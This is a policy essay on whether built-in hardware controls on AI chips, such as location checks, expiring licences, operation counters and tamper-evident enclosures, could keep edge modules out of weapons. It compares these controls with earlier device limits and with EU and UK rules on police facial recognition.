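To check a chip's location, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number shows that the reply is new. The server also measures how long the reply took. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

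greatest possible distance in kilometres = 150 × reply time in milliseconds

Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so 100 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time is more realistic, but a cautious verifier uses 150. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply in 0.8 milliseconds. The chip is at most 120 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan. Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

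The method gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because a slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a busy network. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. By the formula, a timing error of only about 0.2 milliseconds would produce a 20-mile error.

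Ansari cites a study by Brass and Aarne that puts the cost of several dozen landmark servers below $1 million over several years. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare checks that could start within about a year and rate this one as highly effective and not invasive. They point out that it reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored.

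This check is much less precise for an edge device. A mobile connection can easily add 20 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 3,000 kilometres. The Russian city of Omsk is about 450 kilometres from Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, so a server in Astana would need a reply within 3 milliseconds to rule Omsk out. With a 20-millisecond delay, it couldn't even rule out Moscow.

Devices with no connection, such as the self-targeting drones over Zaporizhzhia, can't respond to queries. If a data-centre chip stopped responding, an inspector would have good reason to ask why. But a module in a school robot also stops responding when the robot is put away in a cupboard, so a missing response is weaker grounds for suspicion.

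### Licences that expire

Under an expiring licence, the chip holds a digital certificate that a regulator or manufacturer has signed. The chip checks the certificate's date and signature, and slows down or stops if nobody has renewed it. If an exporter learned that a shipment had gone to Russia, it could refuse to renew those chips' licences.

Ansari describes one proposal in which a chip with an expired licence slows to 1% of its normal speed. That would cripple a data-centre chip training a large model. But 1% of the Jetson Orin Nano Super's speed is about 0.33 TOPS, slightly more than the 0.27 that the small detector needs for one camera. In practice, the chip would run below 0.33 TOPS, so the detector would probably have to process fewer frames. To stop the detector reliably, the module would have to shut down altogether, which could be dangerous in a robot that is carrying something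 or working near people.

The length of the licence is also a problem, because it has to exceed the longest time lawful users spend offline. A sensor in a remote forest may go six months without a connection. An attack drone flies once, usually for a few hours at most, so a six-month licence would rarely expire during the flight.

Licences could still make stockpiling harder. An army that bought a year's supply of modules before a ban would have to use them before their licences ran out or find a way to renew them. A 30-day licence would hinder stockpiling much more than a six-month one, but it would also stop the forest sensor.

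### Counting operations

A chip could also keep a running total of its calculations and stop when it reached an authorised limit. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each of which counts down an allowance and disables part of the chip at zero.
- A separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, which monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip.
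- The performance counters that chips such as Nvidia's H100 already contain. This is the cheapest design and, in Ansari's view, the weakest against an adversary, because engineers built the counters for finding faults.

The security blocks would take up a larger share of a small chip. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need 400 million. That is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors but about 2.4% of the Orin's 17 billion. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against physical attack. If so, both percentages would be higher.

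Even a perfect counter would restrict harmless uses more than dangerous ones. A drone that runs the small detector for a 30-minute flight uses about 490 trillion operations, which the Orin Nano Super could do in 15 seconds at full speed. A shop that uses the same detector to count customers for 12 hours uses 24 times as many every day. Any limit low enough to ground the drone would also switch off the shop's camera within half an hour of opening. Counting makes more sense for training large models, where the total number of operations partly indicates how capable the model will be.

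### Signed software and attestation

With secure boot, a chip checks a digital signature on its basic software before running it, and does not start if the signature is wrong. The H100 does this with keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at the factory.

Jetson modules support secure boot too, but the company that builds the finished product chooses the keys. A maker of delivery robots can use secure boot to stop thieves from installing other software, and an arms maker can use it to protect a weapon. Better use of the module's security features might have kept Ukrainian investigators from reading the code in the Zaporizhzhia drones. Secure boot would limit weapons only if Nvidia or a regulator held the keys.

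Attestation lets someone else check what a device is running. As the device starts, it computes a short digital fingerprint of each piece of software and signs the fingerprints with a key that stays inside the chip. The person checking compares the fingerprints with those of software they have already approved.

In data centres, attestation has been hard to extend to jobs that run on many GPUs. This matters less for edge devices because most have only one AI chip. Ansari thinks Arm's version of attestation could help monitor inference on these devices, but warns that researchers keep finding flaws in the protected areas of small processors.

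Attestation suits operators who cooperate, such as a police force that has to prove its cameras delete non-matches. An offline camera could store signed records until an auditor collected them. Attestation is poorly suited to a Russian drone factory, which has no reason to report how it uses its chips.

### Enclosures that show tampering

All these mechanisms have to keep working even if whoever holds the chip tries to remove them. The best-known design for this is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a guarantee processor that can count operations, enforce a licence or produce signed records of what the chip has done. If sensors detect someone breaking in, the system erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. The designers are confident that some version will work, but they say early versions may have to compromise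 on security and that reaching a high standard could take several years.

Ansari doesn't think the enclosure has to be unbreakable. Against a company or a criminal group, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. Against a state, it should leave evidence of tampering for inspectors to find, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals do on nuclear material. However, nobody will inspect a module in a Russian workshop. Investigators may recover it from wreckage, but only after the attack.

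Price is another obstacle. An enclosure that added $50 to each chip would raise the price of a $32,000 H200 by less than 0.2% and the price of a $249 kit by 20%. A small module in a drone also has to be light and shed heat.

Enclosures might work better against an army than against a small group. Ansari argues that even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time. An army that puts a module in every drone would need thousands, whereas someone who wants a single machine for weapons research would have to alter only one. This advantage would disappear if all the chips shared a flaw, because they would no longer need to be altered separately.

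### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring some of these checks by law, though only for data-centre chips. The original Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

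The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42 to 0 (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*). In June the bill's sponsor proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination.

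Instead of a location signal, the department could accept periodic audits, or statements from a trusted American company that it still controls the chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger with no legal background objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator might know when to expect them. The objection seems right about the wording, but the department could write a stricter rule.

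Huizenga's text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a limit on where the chip will work) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It therefore leaves out most of the mechanisms described above.

The text covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, so it excludes edge hardware. It wouldn't apply to any Jetson module or to the RTX 5090, even though that card is fast enough to need an export licence for some countries.

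Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the defence bill. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week. The final wording may differ from June's, but the debate has been about data-centre chips smuggled to China and has hardly touched on drone parts.

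### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia has started to track some chips without being legally required to. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and reply times to assess whether chips are where they should be, and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

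Three months earlier, when a Jetson turned up in a Russian missile, Nvidia had said it couldn't track products after selling them. The two statements are compatible. A neocloud keeps its servers online and wants to buy more Nvidia chips, so Nvidia can make tracking a condition of doing business. But someone who buys a used Jetson from a robotics laboratory may never deal with Nvidia.

### Tracking cheap devices in large numbers

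A tracking system could easily handle messages from millions of edge devices. If ten million replied once a day, its servers would receive about 116 replies per second on average. Following up on the devices that don't reply would be harder. If 1% of 100,000 data-centre GPUs missed a check each month, investigators would have 1,000 cases a month, many at the same few companies. The same rate among a million edge modules would produce 10,000 cases spread over schools, farms and private homes, and each investigation would probably cost more than the module.

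A tracking system has to know who owns each module, so every resale would need a formal transfer. If the first owner forgot this step, or the manufacturer closed its servers, an honest buyer could end up with a module that doesn't work.

A more practical design would check a module once, when someone first switches it on. The module would have to connect to the manufacturer, give its serial number and answer a location check before it worked. It could then stay offline for years. Investigators would learn roughly where the module was when it came into use, and the maker could refuse to activate modules from a shipment reported as diverted. A wired connection would help the location check because the delay is shorter than on a mobile network. The check wouldn't show where a module went if someone activated it lawfully and sold it later.

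Distributors could also ask a buyer at short notice to return a few modules chosen at random, adapting a low-tech check that Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective for data-centre chips. If a company bought 500 modules and secretly passed 100 of them to Russia, a request for five random serial numbers would have about a 67% chance of including at least one missing module. The company might have an honest reason for not returning a module, such as having built it into a robot, so the distributor would need to accept other proof.

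Any of these rules would apply only to chips whose makers have to obey them. If American modules became hard to activate, Russia would have one more reason to switch to Chinese ones.

An asterisk in the table marks an inference about edge hardware. Ansari rates mechanisms mainly for data-centre chips and doesn't treat signed software or approved models as separate ones.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Feasibility on an edge module | Main reason |
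|---|---|---|---|
| Location by reply time | Near-term in software | Good at first activation, poor afterwards* | Many devices are offline or on slow connections |
| Expiring licence | Needs research | Fair against stockpiling, poor in flight* | Lawful users may be offline longer than a weapon flies |
| Counting operations | Needs research | Poor* | A shop camera does more arithmetic than a drone |
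| Signed software | No separate rating | Available now | The product's maker usually holds the keys |
| Approved models only | No separate rating | Good in closed products, poor on open modules* | Developers constantly change their models |
| Attestation | Near-term with existing features | Good if the operator cooperates* | Someone has to ask for the report and check it |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Needs research | Poor on the cheapest modules* | The enclosure adds cost, and nobody inspects the device |

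### A chip doesn't know what its work is for

Better engineering could solve some of these problems, but not the problem that the same computation can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. To run an object detector, a chip multiplies and adds numbers from an image to produce a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score. A rescue team can use the list to find a lost hiker, a shop can use it to count customers, and a weapon can use it to choose someone to attack. The model and the arithmetic may be identical in all three cases.

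The calculations that follow don't distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones either. A drone that keeps a person in the centre of its picture may be filming a cyclist or flying towards a soldier. The two uses differ in what the drone carries and what its operator intends, neither of which the chip can measure.

Software can recognise broad kinds of computing. Ansari reports that classifiers have distinguished AI training from other work in cloud data centres with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to hide what they are doing. But classifiers may not be able to tell a rescue drone from an attack drone, because the two may run the same calculations, unlike AI training and weather forecasting.

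Even if a classifier could somehow recognise weapons with 95% accuracy, disabling the modules it flagged would harm many lawful users. If 60,000 out of a million modules were in weapons, the classifier would correctly flag 57,000 of them and wrongly flag 47,000 of the other 940,000. Lawful users would therefore own 45% of the disabled modules.

Limiting where a chip works could be a rough substitute for limiting what it is used for, since a module that doesn't work in Russia is less useful to the Russian army. But Russia uses its drones over Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces, rescuers and farmers need modules too. A chip that stopped working near the front would disable weapons on both sides. Satellite signals are also often jammed there, so the weapon might not be able to determine its location reliably.

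### Allowing only approved models

A regulator could try to get around this by judging models before they reach the chip. It would examine a model and sign its fingerprint, and the chip would run only models with a valid signature. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so nobody could alter an approved model and keep the approval.

This moves the decision to a person who can ask questions. An examiner could reject a model with categories for different kinds of military tank, or one trained to match faces against a list. Most cases would be harder to judge. The software in the Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently trained to find objects such as propane tanks, and a company that inspects industrial sites might want a model that does the same. The examiner would also have to approve the software around the model, because that software can turn a list of detected objects into a decision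 to attack.

Requiring signatures for models would severely restrict open computing. A robotics student who retrains a model several times in an afternoon would need a new signature each time. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and spending one hour examining each would take one person about 1,000 years of full-time work. Developers could have an exemption for testing, but an arms maker could claim the same exemption.

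Whoever held the signing keys would also have a lot of power. Ansari warns that central control over computing could let established AI companies shut out competitors, suppress academic and open-source research, or help authoritarian governments. A government could refuse to sign a model that helps people get around censorship.

The idea makes more sense for a closed product with one job. The maker of a shop camera could lock it to a model that counts people and doesn't make face templates, and a law could require this. Buyers wouldn't lose much, because few people want to program a shop camera. The limit would work because the maker decides in advance what the camera is for, which nobody can do for a general-purpose module.

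### Whether the control is a weakness in itself

Any feature that lets a manufacturer or government locate or disable a chip could let someone else do the same. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes this argument against the Senate bill. American government agencies, armed forces and power companies use the same chips that the United States exports, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking feature might be able to locate their chips or shut them down.

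The risk varies with the mechanism. A location check that only answers a server is less dangerous than an off-switch, because breaking into it doesn't by itself stop the chip. With an expiring licence, an attacker could stop a hospital's scanners by blocking the renewal server, without touching the chips. Huizenga's text doesn't oblige the department to require kill switches, or anything else that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, but it doesn't forbid the department from requiring them.

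A foreign government that depends on American chips may also not want Washington to be able to turn those chips off. FlexHEG's designers say that fully automatic enforcement on the device is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as a violation of their sovereignty. They suggest requiring a majority of a group of governments, or all of them, to approve an operating licence. That would make abuse by one country harder, but it could also delay action against a smuggler if the governments disagreed.

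Designers can reduce the privacy risk. One recommendation is to publish the design of the guarantee processor so that outside experts can look for hidden functions. Attestation can prove that a device runs approved software without revealing the images it processes. FlexHEG could also send anonymous location replies, which would show that a genuine chip was in a permitted country without revealing which chip it was.

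Anonymity makes enforcement harder, though, because an investigator looking for smuggled modules needs to know which ones have stopped replying. Ansari concludes that a system can't provide both perfect privacy and perfect verification. The conflict is sharper for edge devices than for data centres. A server chip's location identifies a building that its owner may already have declared, while the location of a chip in a phone or laptop usually identifies a person. A control meant to limit surveillance could therefore add to it by creating a record of where that person goes.

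## What earlier limits built into devices achieved

Nobody has tried most of the proposed chip mechanisms on cheap devices, but makers of other mass-market products have long built in limits on what buyers can do with them. Satellite-navigation receivers, thermal cameras, copiers, drones and gaming cards have all had such limits. The history of these limits suggests which kinds last and which fail.

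### Satellite navigation above a set speed

A GPS receiver calculates its position and speed from satellite signals, which would help someone steer a ballistic missile. Many receivers therefore stop giving a position above 1,000 knots (514 metres per second) or 60,000 feet (about 18,300 metres). Engineers call these "COCOM limits", after the Cold War group through which Western countries coordinated export controls. Inside GNSS's *U.S. Satellite Export Policy Report Retains GPS Restrictions* quotes older wording of the US munitions list that contains the same figures.

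The current US rule for civil receivers is simpler. Kim (2022) explains in *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* that missile controls apply to receivers that are designed for aircraft and can navigate at more than 600 metres per second. The figure comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, through which governments coordinate limits on missile exports. Ordinary commercial receivers are much less restricted. The law doesn't require makers to install a speed cut-off, but it gives them a good reason to, because receivers without one are harder to export.

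The receiver only has to check numbers it has already calculated against fixed limits. An airliner flies at about 250 metres per second, while a ballistic missile needs roughly 1,700 metres per second to reach a target 300 kilometres away, even ignoring air resistance. A speed limit anywhere between those two figures separates missiles from almost all lawful users. Satellites and research rockets are exceptions, but their operators can get unrestricted receivers by completing export paperwork.

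A small design choice in GPS receivers can burden lawful users, such as people who fly weather balloons. Make's *GPS Units Disable Themselves If They Go Faster Than 1,200 MPH* (2011) reports that some manufacturers cut off navigation only when a receiver exceeds both the speed and altitude limits, while others do so when it exceeds either one. A receiver of the second kind fails on a high-altitude balloon, even if the balloon is moving slowly. Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits* describes a Trimble receiver of this kind that keeps resetting until it is back within the limits.

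The cut-off has lasted for decades, but there is no public count of the missiles it has prevented. It can't stop a state that makes its own receivers, so it probably hinders smaller missile programmes most. It also doesn't stop drones or most cruise missiles. A Tomahawk flies at about 245 metres per second and a propeller-driven Shahed at about 50, so a speed limit low enough to block either would also affect civilian aircraft.

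### Thermal cameras at 9 frames a second

The United States requires a licence to export many uncooled thermal cameras, which are smaller and cheaper than cooled ones, but its main controls exempt those that record no more than 9 frames a second. A higher frame rate shows more of a moving object's path, according to the Federal Register (2009). A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour moves about 3 metres between frames at 9 frames a second, and less than half a metre at 60. A slow camera is good enough to find missing insulation in a wall, but it makes a moving vehicle harder to follow.

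Many manufacturers sell fast and slow versions of the same camera model, according to a note from the US Department of Energy. The slow version gives every user a jerky picture rather than trying to recognise military use, and the export rules give manufacturers an incentive to sell it that way. In 2009 the US government also began to require a licence for software that could raise a camera's frame rate above 9 frames per second, because it could have turned exported slow cameras into fast ones.

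Slowing the cameras didn't keep them out of weapons. The US government said in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2016), that it had found 9-frame cameras built into foreign military products. One company objected that it knew of no such case and that these cameras were often cheap consumer goods sold in shops. The government replied in the final rule, the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2016), that it was aware of the cameras "being used and advertised in foreign military commodities". It fell back on a rule about the buyer. From 31 December 2016, exporters needed a licence if they knew that a slow camera was going to a military user or into military equipment.

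Foreign competition also weakened the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012) found that uncooled cameras of every size were already available from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on such exports. By 2024 China was among the countries making them, according to the bureau's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024). That rule removed the licence requirement for military users in close allied countries, after the bureau had approved thousands of applications and refused none. Under the eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) of certain cameras*, slow cameras going into foreign military equipment still needed a licence in August 2026, except in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

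### Copiers and software that block banknotes

In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, authorised a system to stop people from forging money with home computers. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed it, says leading hardware and software makers adopted it voluntarily. The central banks gave these companies the code for free, and Adobe added it to Photoshop in October 2003, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004).

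The system relies on a digital watermark that central banks put in a banknote's artwork, according to Currency News. When a copier or program detects the watermark, it stops the job and alerts the user. Central banks want the notes to be recognised and also design them, so they can make them easy to recognise.

Lawful users give up very little. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that they won't notice any difference in performance, and that independent tests found no effect on privacy. Anyone who needs a picture of a banknote for a lawful purpose can ask the central bank for one. The system has lasted more than twenty years. The group now has 36 members, and its agreement for the watermark runs to the end of 2029.

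The number of forgeries prevented by the block on copying banknotes is much harder to estimate. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) reports that digital methods accounted for less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States in 1995 and 54% in 2005. But the total value of counterfeits passed there stayed at roughly $40 million to $50 million a year. Photoshop had the block for only the last two of those ten years, and older printers and programs without it kept working. These figures can't separate the effect of the block from the effects of better banknotes or police work.

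Central banks describe the system as one layer of protection, alongside features that shopkeepers can see and feel, so it doesn't have to stop professionals. Someone who tries to copy a $20 note at home may well give up when the screen shows a warning.

### DJI's no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, introduced geofencing in 2013, when few countries had detailed drone rules and no regulator had asked for it. The drone compared its satellite position with a stored map and wouldn't fly in restricted zones, such as those around airports and prisons, unless DJI unlocked it.

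On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its no-fly zones in the United States into warnings (DJI, 2025). It had done the same in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, starting in January 2024. The app still alerts pilots but no longer stops them from flying over places such as nuclear power plants and wildfires, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

In a later post, DJI said the zones had become a burden on lawful pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve a flight near an airport instantly through an automated system, but pilots then also had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request. Emergency services faced the same delay. DJI's map also followed an international standard for airports that didn't always match the FAA's zones.

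DJI says there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe after warnings replaced the blocks, but it gives no figures. Without them, nobody can tell whether the warnings work as well as the blocks did, or whether the blocks ever prevented much.

DJI removed its drones' no-fly zones because it no longer wanted them, and any voluntary limit can end this way. It did so through an update to its flight apps, so the change reached drones it had sold years earlier.

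### Nvidia's mining limiter

Cryptocurrency miners earn digital coins by repeating a calculation as fast as they can, and graphics cards are good at it. By early 2021 miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find one. On 18 February Nvidia announced that it would limit mining on its new RTX 3060 (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). No government required this, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in the limit because it was launching separate cards for miners.

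Nvidia's software for the RTX 3060 graphics card looked for attributes of the calculation used to mine Ethereum, then a leading cryptocurrency, and cut mining speed by about half, according to IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*. This is the closest of the five cases to on-device AI, because the card had to recognise a kind of computation. Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise, because the network accepted answers from only one published algorithm, so miners couldn't switch to another and still earn Ethereum's coins.

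An Nvidia spokesman said a "secure handshake" between the chip, its firmware and the driver software prevented removal of the mining limit, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. In mid-March Nvidia admitted it had accidentally released software that removed the limit on some cards, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports. It restored the limit and extended it to more cards in May. Developers of mining programs soon got around it and later defeated it completely, according to Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter*.

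The money at stake gave miners a reason to remove the RTX 3060's mining limiter. Broekhuijsen reports in *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* that the card could earn up to $7 a day from mining even with the limiter on. At that rate, a card with a list price of $329 would pay for itself in about seven weeks, before electricity. If removing the limiter added $2 a day per card, a miner with 1,000 cards would gain $2,000 a day. A developer who found a way to remove it could also share the method with every other miner.

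Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, so the limiter had to work for only 19 months. Nvidia removed the limiter the following month without mentioning the change in its release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* tested one card, which mined about 37% faster with the new software.

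### Scoring the limits

This table scores the five earlier limits, then possible limits on three uses of on-device AI, for features that seem to help a limit last. A score of 2 means the feature is clearly present, 1 means partly present and 0 means mostly absent. The scores are judgements.

| Limit | Recognisable signature | Few makers | Low cost to lawful users | Little reward for breaking it | No network link needed |
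|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Slow thermal cameras | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Banknote blocking | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| DJI's no-fly zones | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AI for drone guidance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI for face recognition | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AI for weapons advice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Adding up each row would be misleading, because a large enough reward for breaking a limit can cancel out all its other advantages. The satellite-navigation cut-off and the mining limiter both total 8, but the cut-off has lasted for decades while the limiter failed within months.

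Built-in limits work least well for **drone guidance**. A chip can't distinguish weapons use from other uses, several companies make suitable chips, and lawful drones need the same abilities. An army also has far more to gain from defeating a limit than a cryptocurrency miner does, and it can put a whole engineering team to work on the problem. If the team spent $1 million defeating the limit on one model of module, and the army used 60,000 of those modules a year, the cost would be about $17 per drone in the first year. A fixed cap on speed would work without a network link, but a location check or an expiring licence would not.

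**Face recognition** is a more mixed case, because the number of enrolled faces can be counted. A phone needs only a few face templates to unlock for its owner, while a police watchlist may hold thousands. A maker could therefore cap how many faces a door lock or phone can enrol, almost as simply as setting a speed limit. The cap would have to be higher for photo apps that sort pictures by person. It also wouldn't stop a camera from sending templates to a server for matching. On an open module such as a Jetson, the buyer writes the software and could leave the cap out.

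Requests for weapons advice are sometimes easy to recognise from their wording, and a model can refuse them without a network connection. Only a few developers make the strongest open-weight models, so they could agree on common safeguards, much as the makers of imaging software did for banknotes. But users can remove the refusals from a model they have downloaded, and a determined attacker has a strong reason to do so.

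### Where the comparison is weak

A device can measure speed, height and position, and it can identify a banknote by a mark put there for machines to find. It has no similar way to detect what it is being used for. Nobody can print a watermark on every face or vehicle that software should leave alone, so even the success of banknote blocking is weak evidence that a camera could be prevented from following a person.

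A warning on a screen may stop a casual forger, but an army at war won't give up so easily. The mining limiter is probably the best guide to how well-funded opponents behave, but miners had much less money than a state.

How long a limit lasts is also a poor measure of its success. The satellite-navigation and banknote limits may have lasted because they work, or because they bother so few people that nobody has campaigned against them. There is no good estimate of the harm either one prevented.

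### An idea from car cameras

The United States encouraged makers to slow thermal cameras and build cut-offs into receivers by making the unrestricted versions harder to export, rather than by ordering the limits directly. This approach could still be useful for AI hardware, but it gives a company a reason to offer a limited version only if the full one needs a licence. Jetson modules can go to most countries without a licence, so Nvidia has little to gain from limiting them.

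If the government started requiring licences for edge modules, it could copy another part of the thermal camera rules. Those rules exempt a camera built into a passenger car, at any frame rate, if it only helps the driver and stops working when someone takes it out. An edge module tied to a hospital scanner in the same way would be much less useful to a drone factory, and the hospital would lose only some ease of repair. But laboratories and small robotics firms need modules sold on their own, and a smuggler could keep buying those.

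## Regulating the operator instead of the device

A limit built into new chips does not affect the hardware already in cameras, police vans and drone workshops, but governments can still regulate the people who use it. A rule against an act, such as picking out wanted people in a crowd, applies wherever the model runs. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example of a use that EU law forbids, in which police install mobile cameras with AI face recognition in a shopping mall to find wanted people. The police would break the same rule if the cameras sent their video to a data centre for analysis.

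These rules bind only operators that someone can inspect or punish. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-search service from billions of photographs it found online. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using the service unlawfully, and ordered the force to train its staff. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview itself about €90 million in total. The company had no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable.

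### The EU's ban on live identification

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans police from using remote biometric identification in real time in places open to the public, with some exceptions. Such identification means recognising people from a distance by physical features such as their faces, usually without their involvement. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*. The Act also forbids anyone to build a face database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

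Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions to the ban on live identification. Police may look for missing people and for particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking. They may respond to an imminent threat to someone's life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for a suspect in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

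A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, normally in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* sets out. In an emergency, police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours and, if it is refused, stop and delete the data. The exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* quotes a warning that this could lead to different rules across member states.

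The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore run the cameras that the police can't, although national law and human rights law may still restrict it. The ban on live identification also doesn't cover private operators such as shops, which must follow data protection law instead. The ban applies only to use, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* explains that companies can still develop and sell live systems because police may lawfully use them under the exceptions.

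The biggest gap probably comes from the meaning of "real-time". Freshfields says that identification generally stops being real-time once the person is likely to have left the place where the camera recorded them. Police who filmed a march and searched the faces that evening would be outside the ban. They couldn't stop anyone on the spot, but would still learn who attended. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asks whether the ban is "much ado about nothing" and examines the distinction between real-time and later identification.

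In 2025, Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended, an offence punishable by a fine. The AI Act's ban on live identification has exceptions for serious crimes, but attending a banned march is far less serious than those, so whether the ban applied depended largely on how fast the police searched the images. Civil liberties groups argued that a quick search of newly captured images counts as live identification.

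The Act classifies later searches as "high-risk" and sets separate requirements for them. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, later searches are governed mainly by national law and the EU's data protection rules for police. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the Omnibus for mostly giving the EU more time.

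The Omnibus, which received final approval from EU governments on 29 June 2026, kept the ban on live identification. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that it added a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gave the EU's AI Office more clearly defined powers over some AI systems, but national authorities stay in charge of systems for law enforcement.

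Companies that break the Act's bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a police force might face no financial penalty.

### Live facial recognition in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales can use live facial recognition without a judge's approval. A senior officer in the force approves each operation. No law deals specifically with the technology, so forces rely on their general powers and have to comply with data protection, equality and human rights law. The government is planning a specific law.

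Courts have enforced those general laws. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The force also hadn't done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The ruling didn't ban the technology, and police forces wrote more detailed policies. The Metropolitan Police has since won a court challenge to its own use of live facial recognition.

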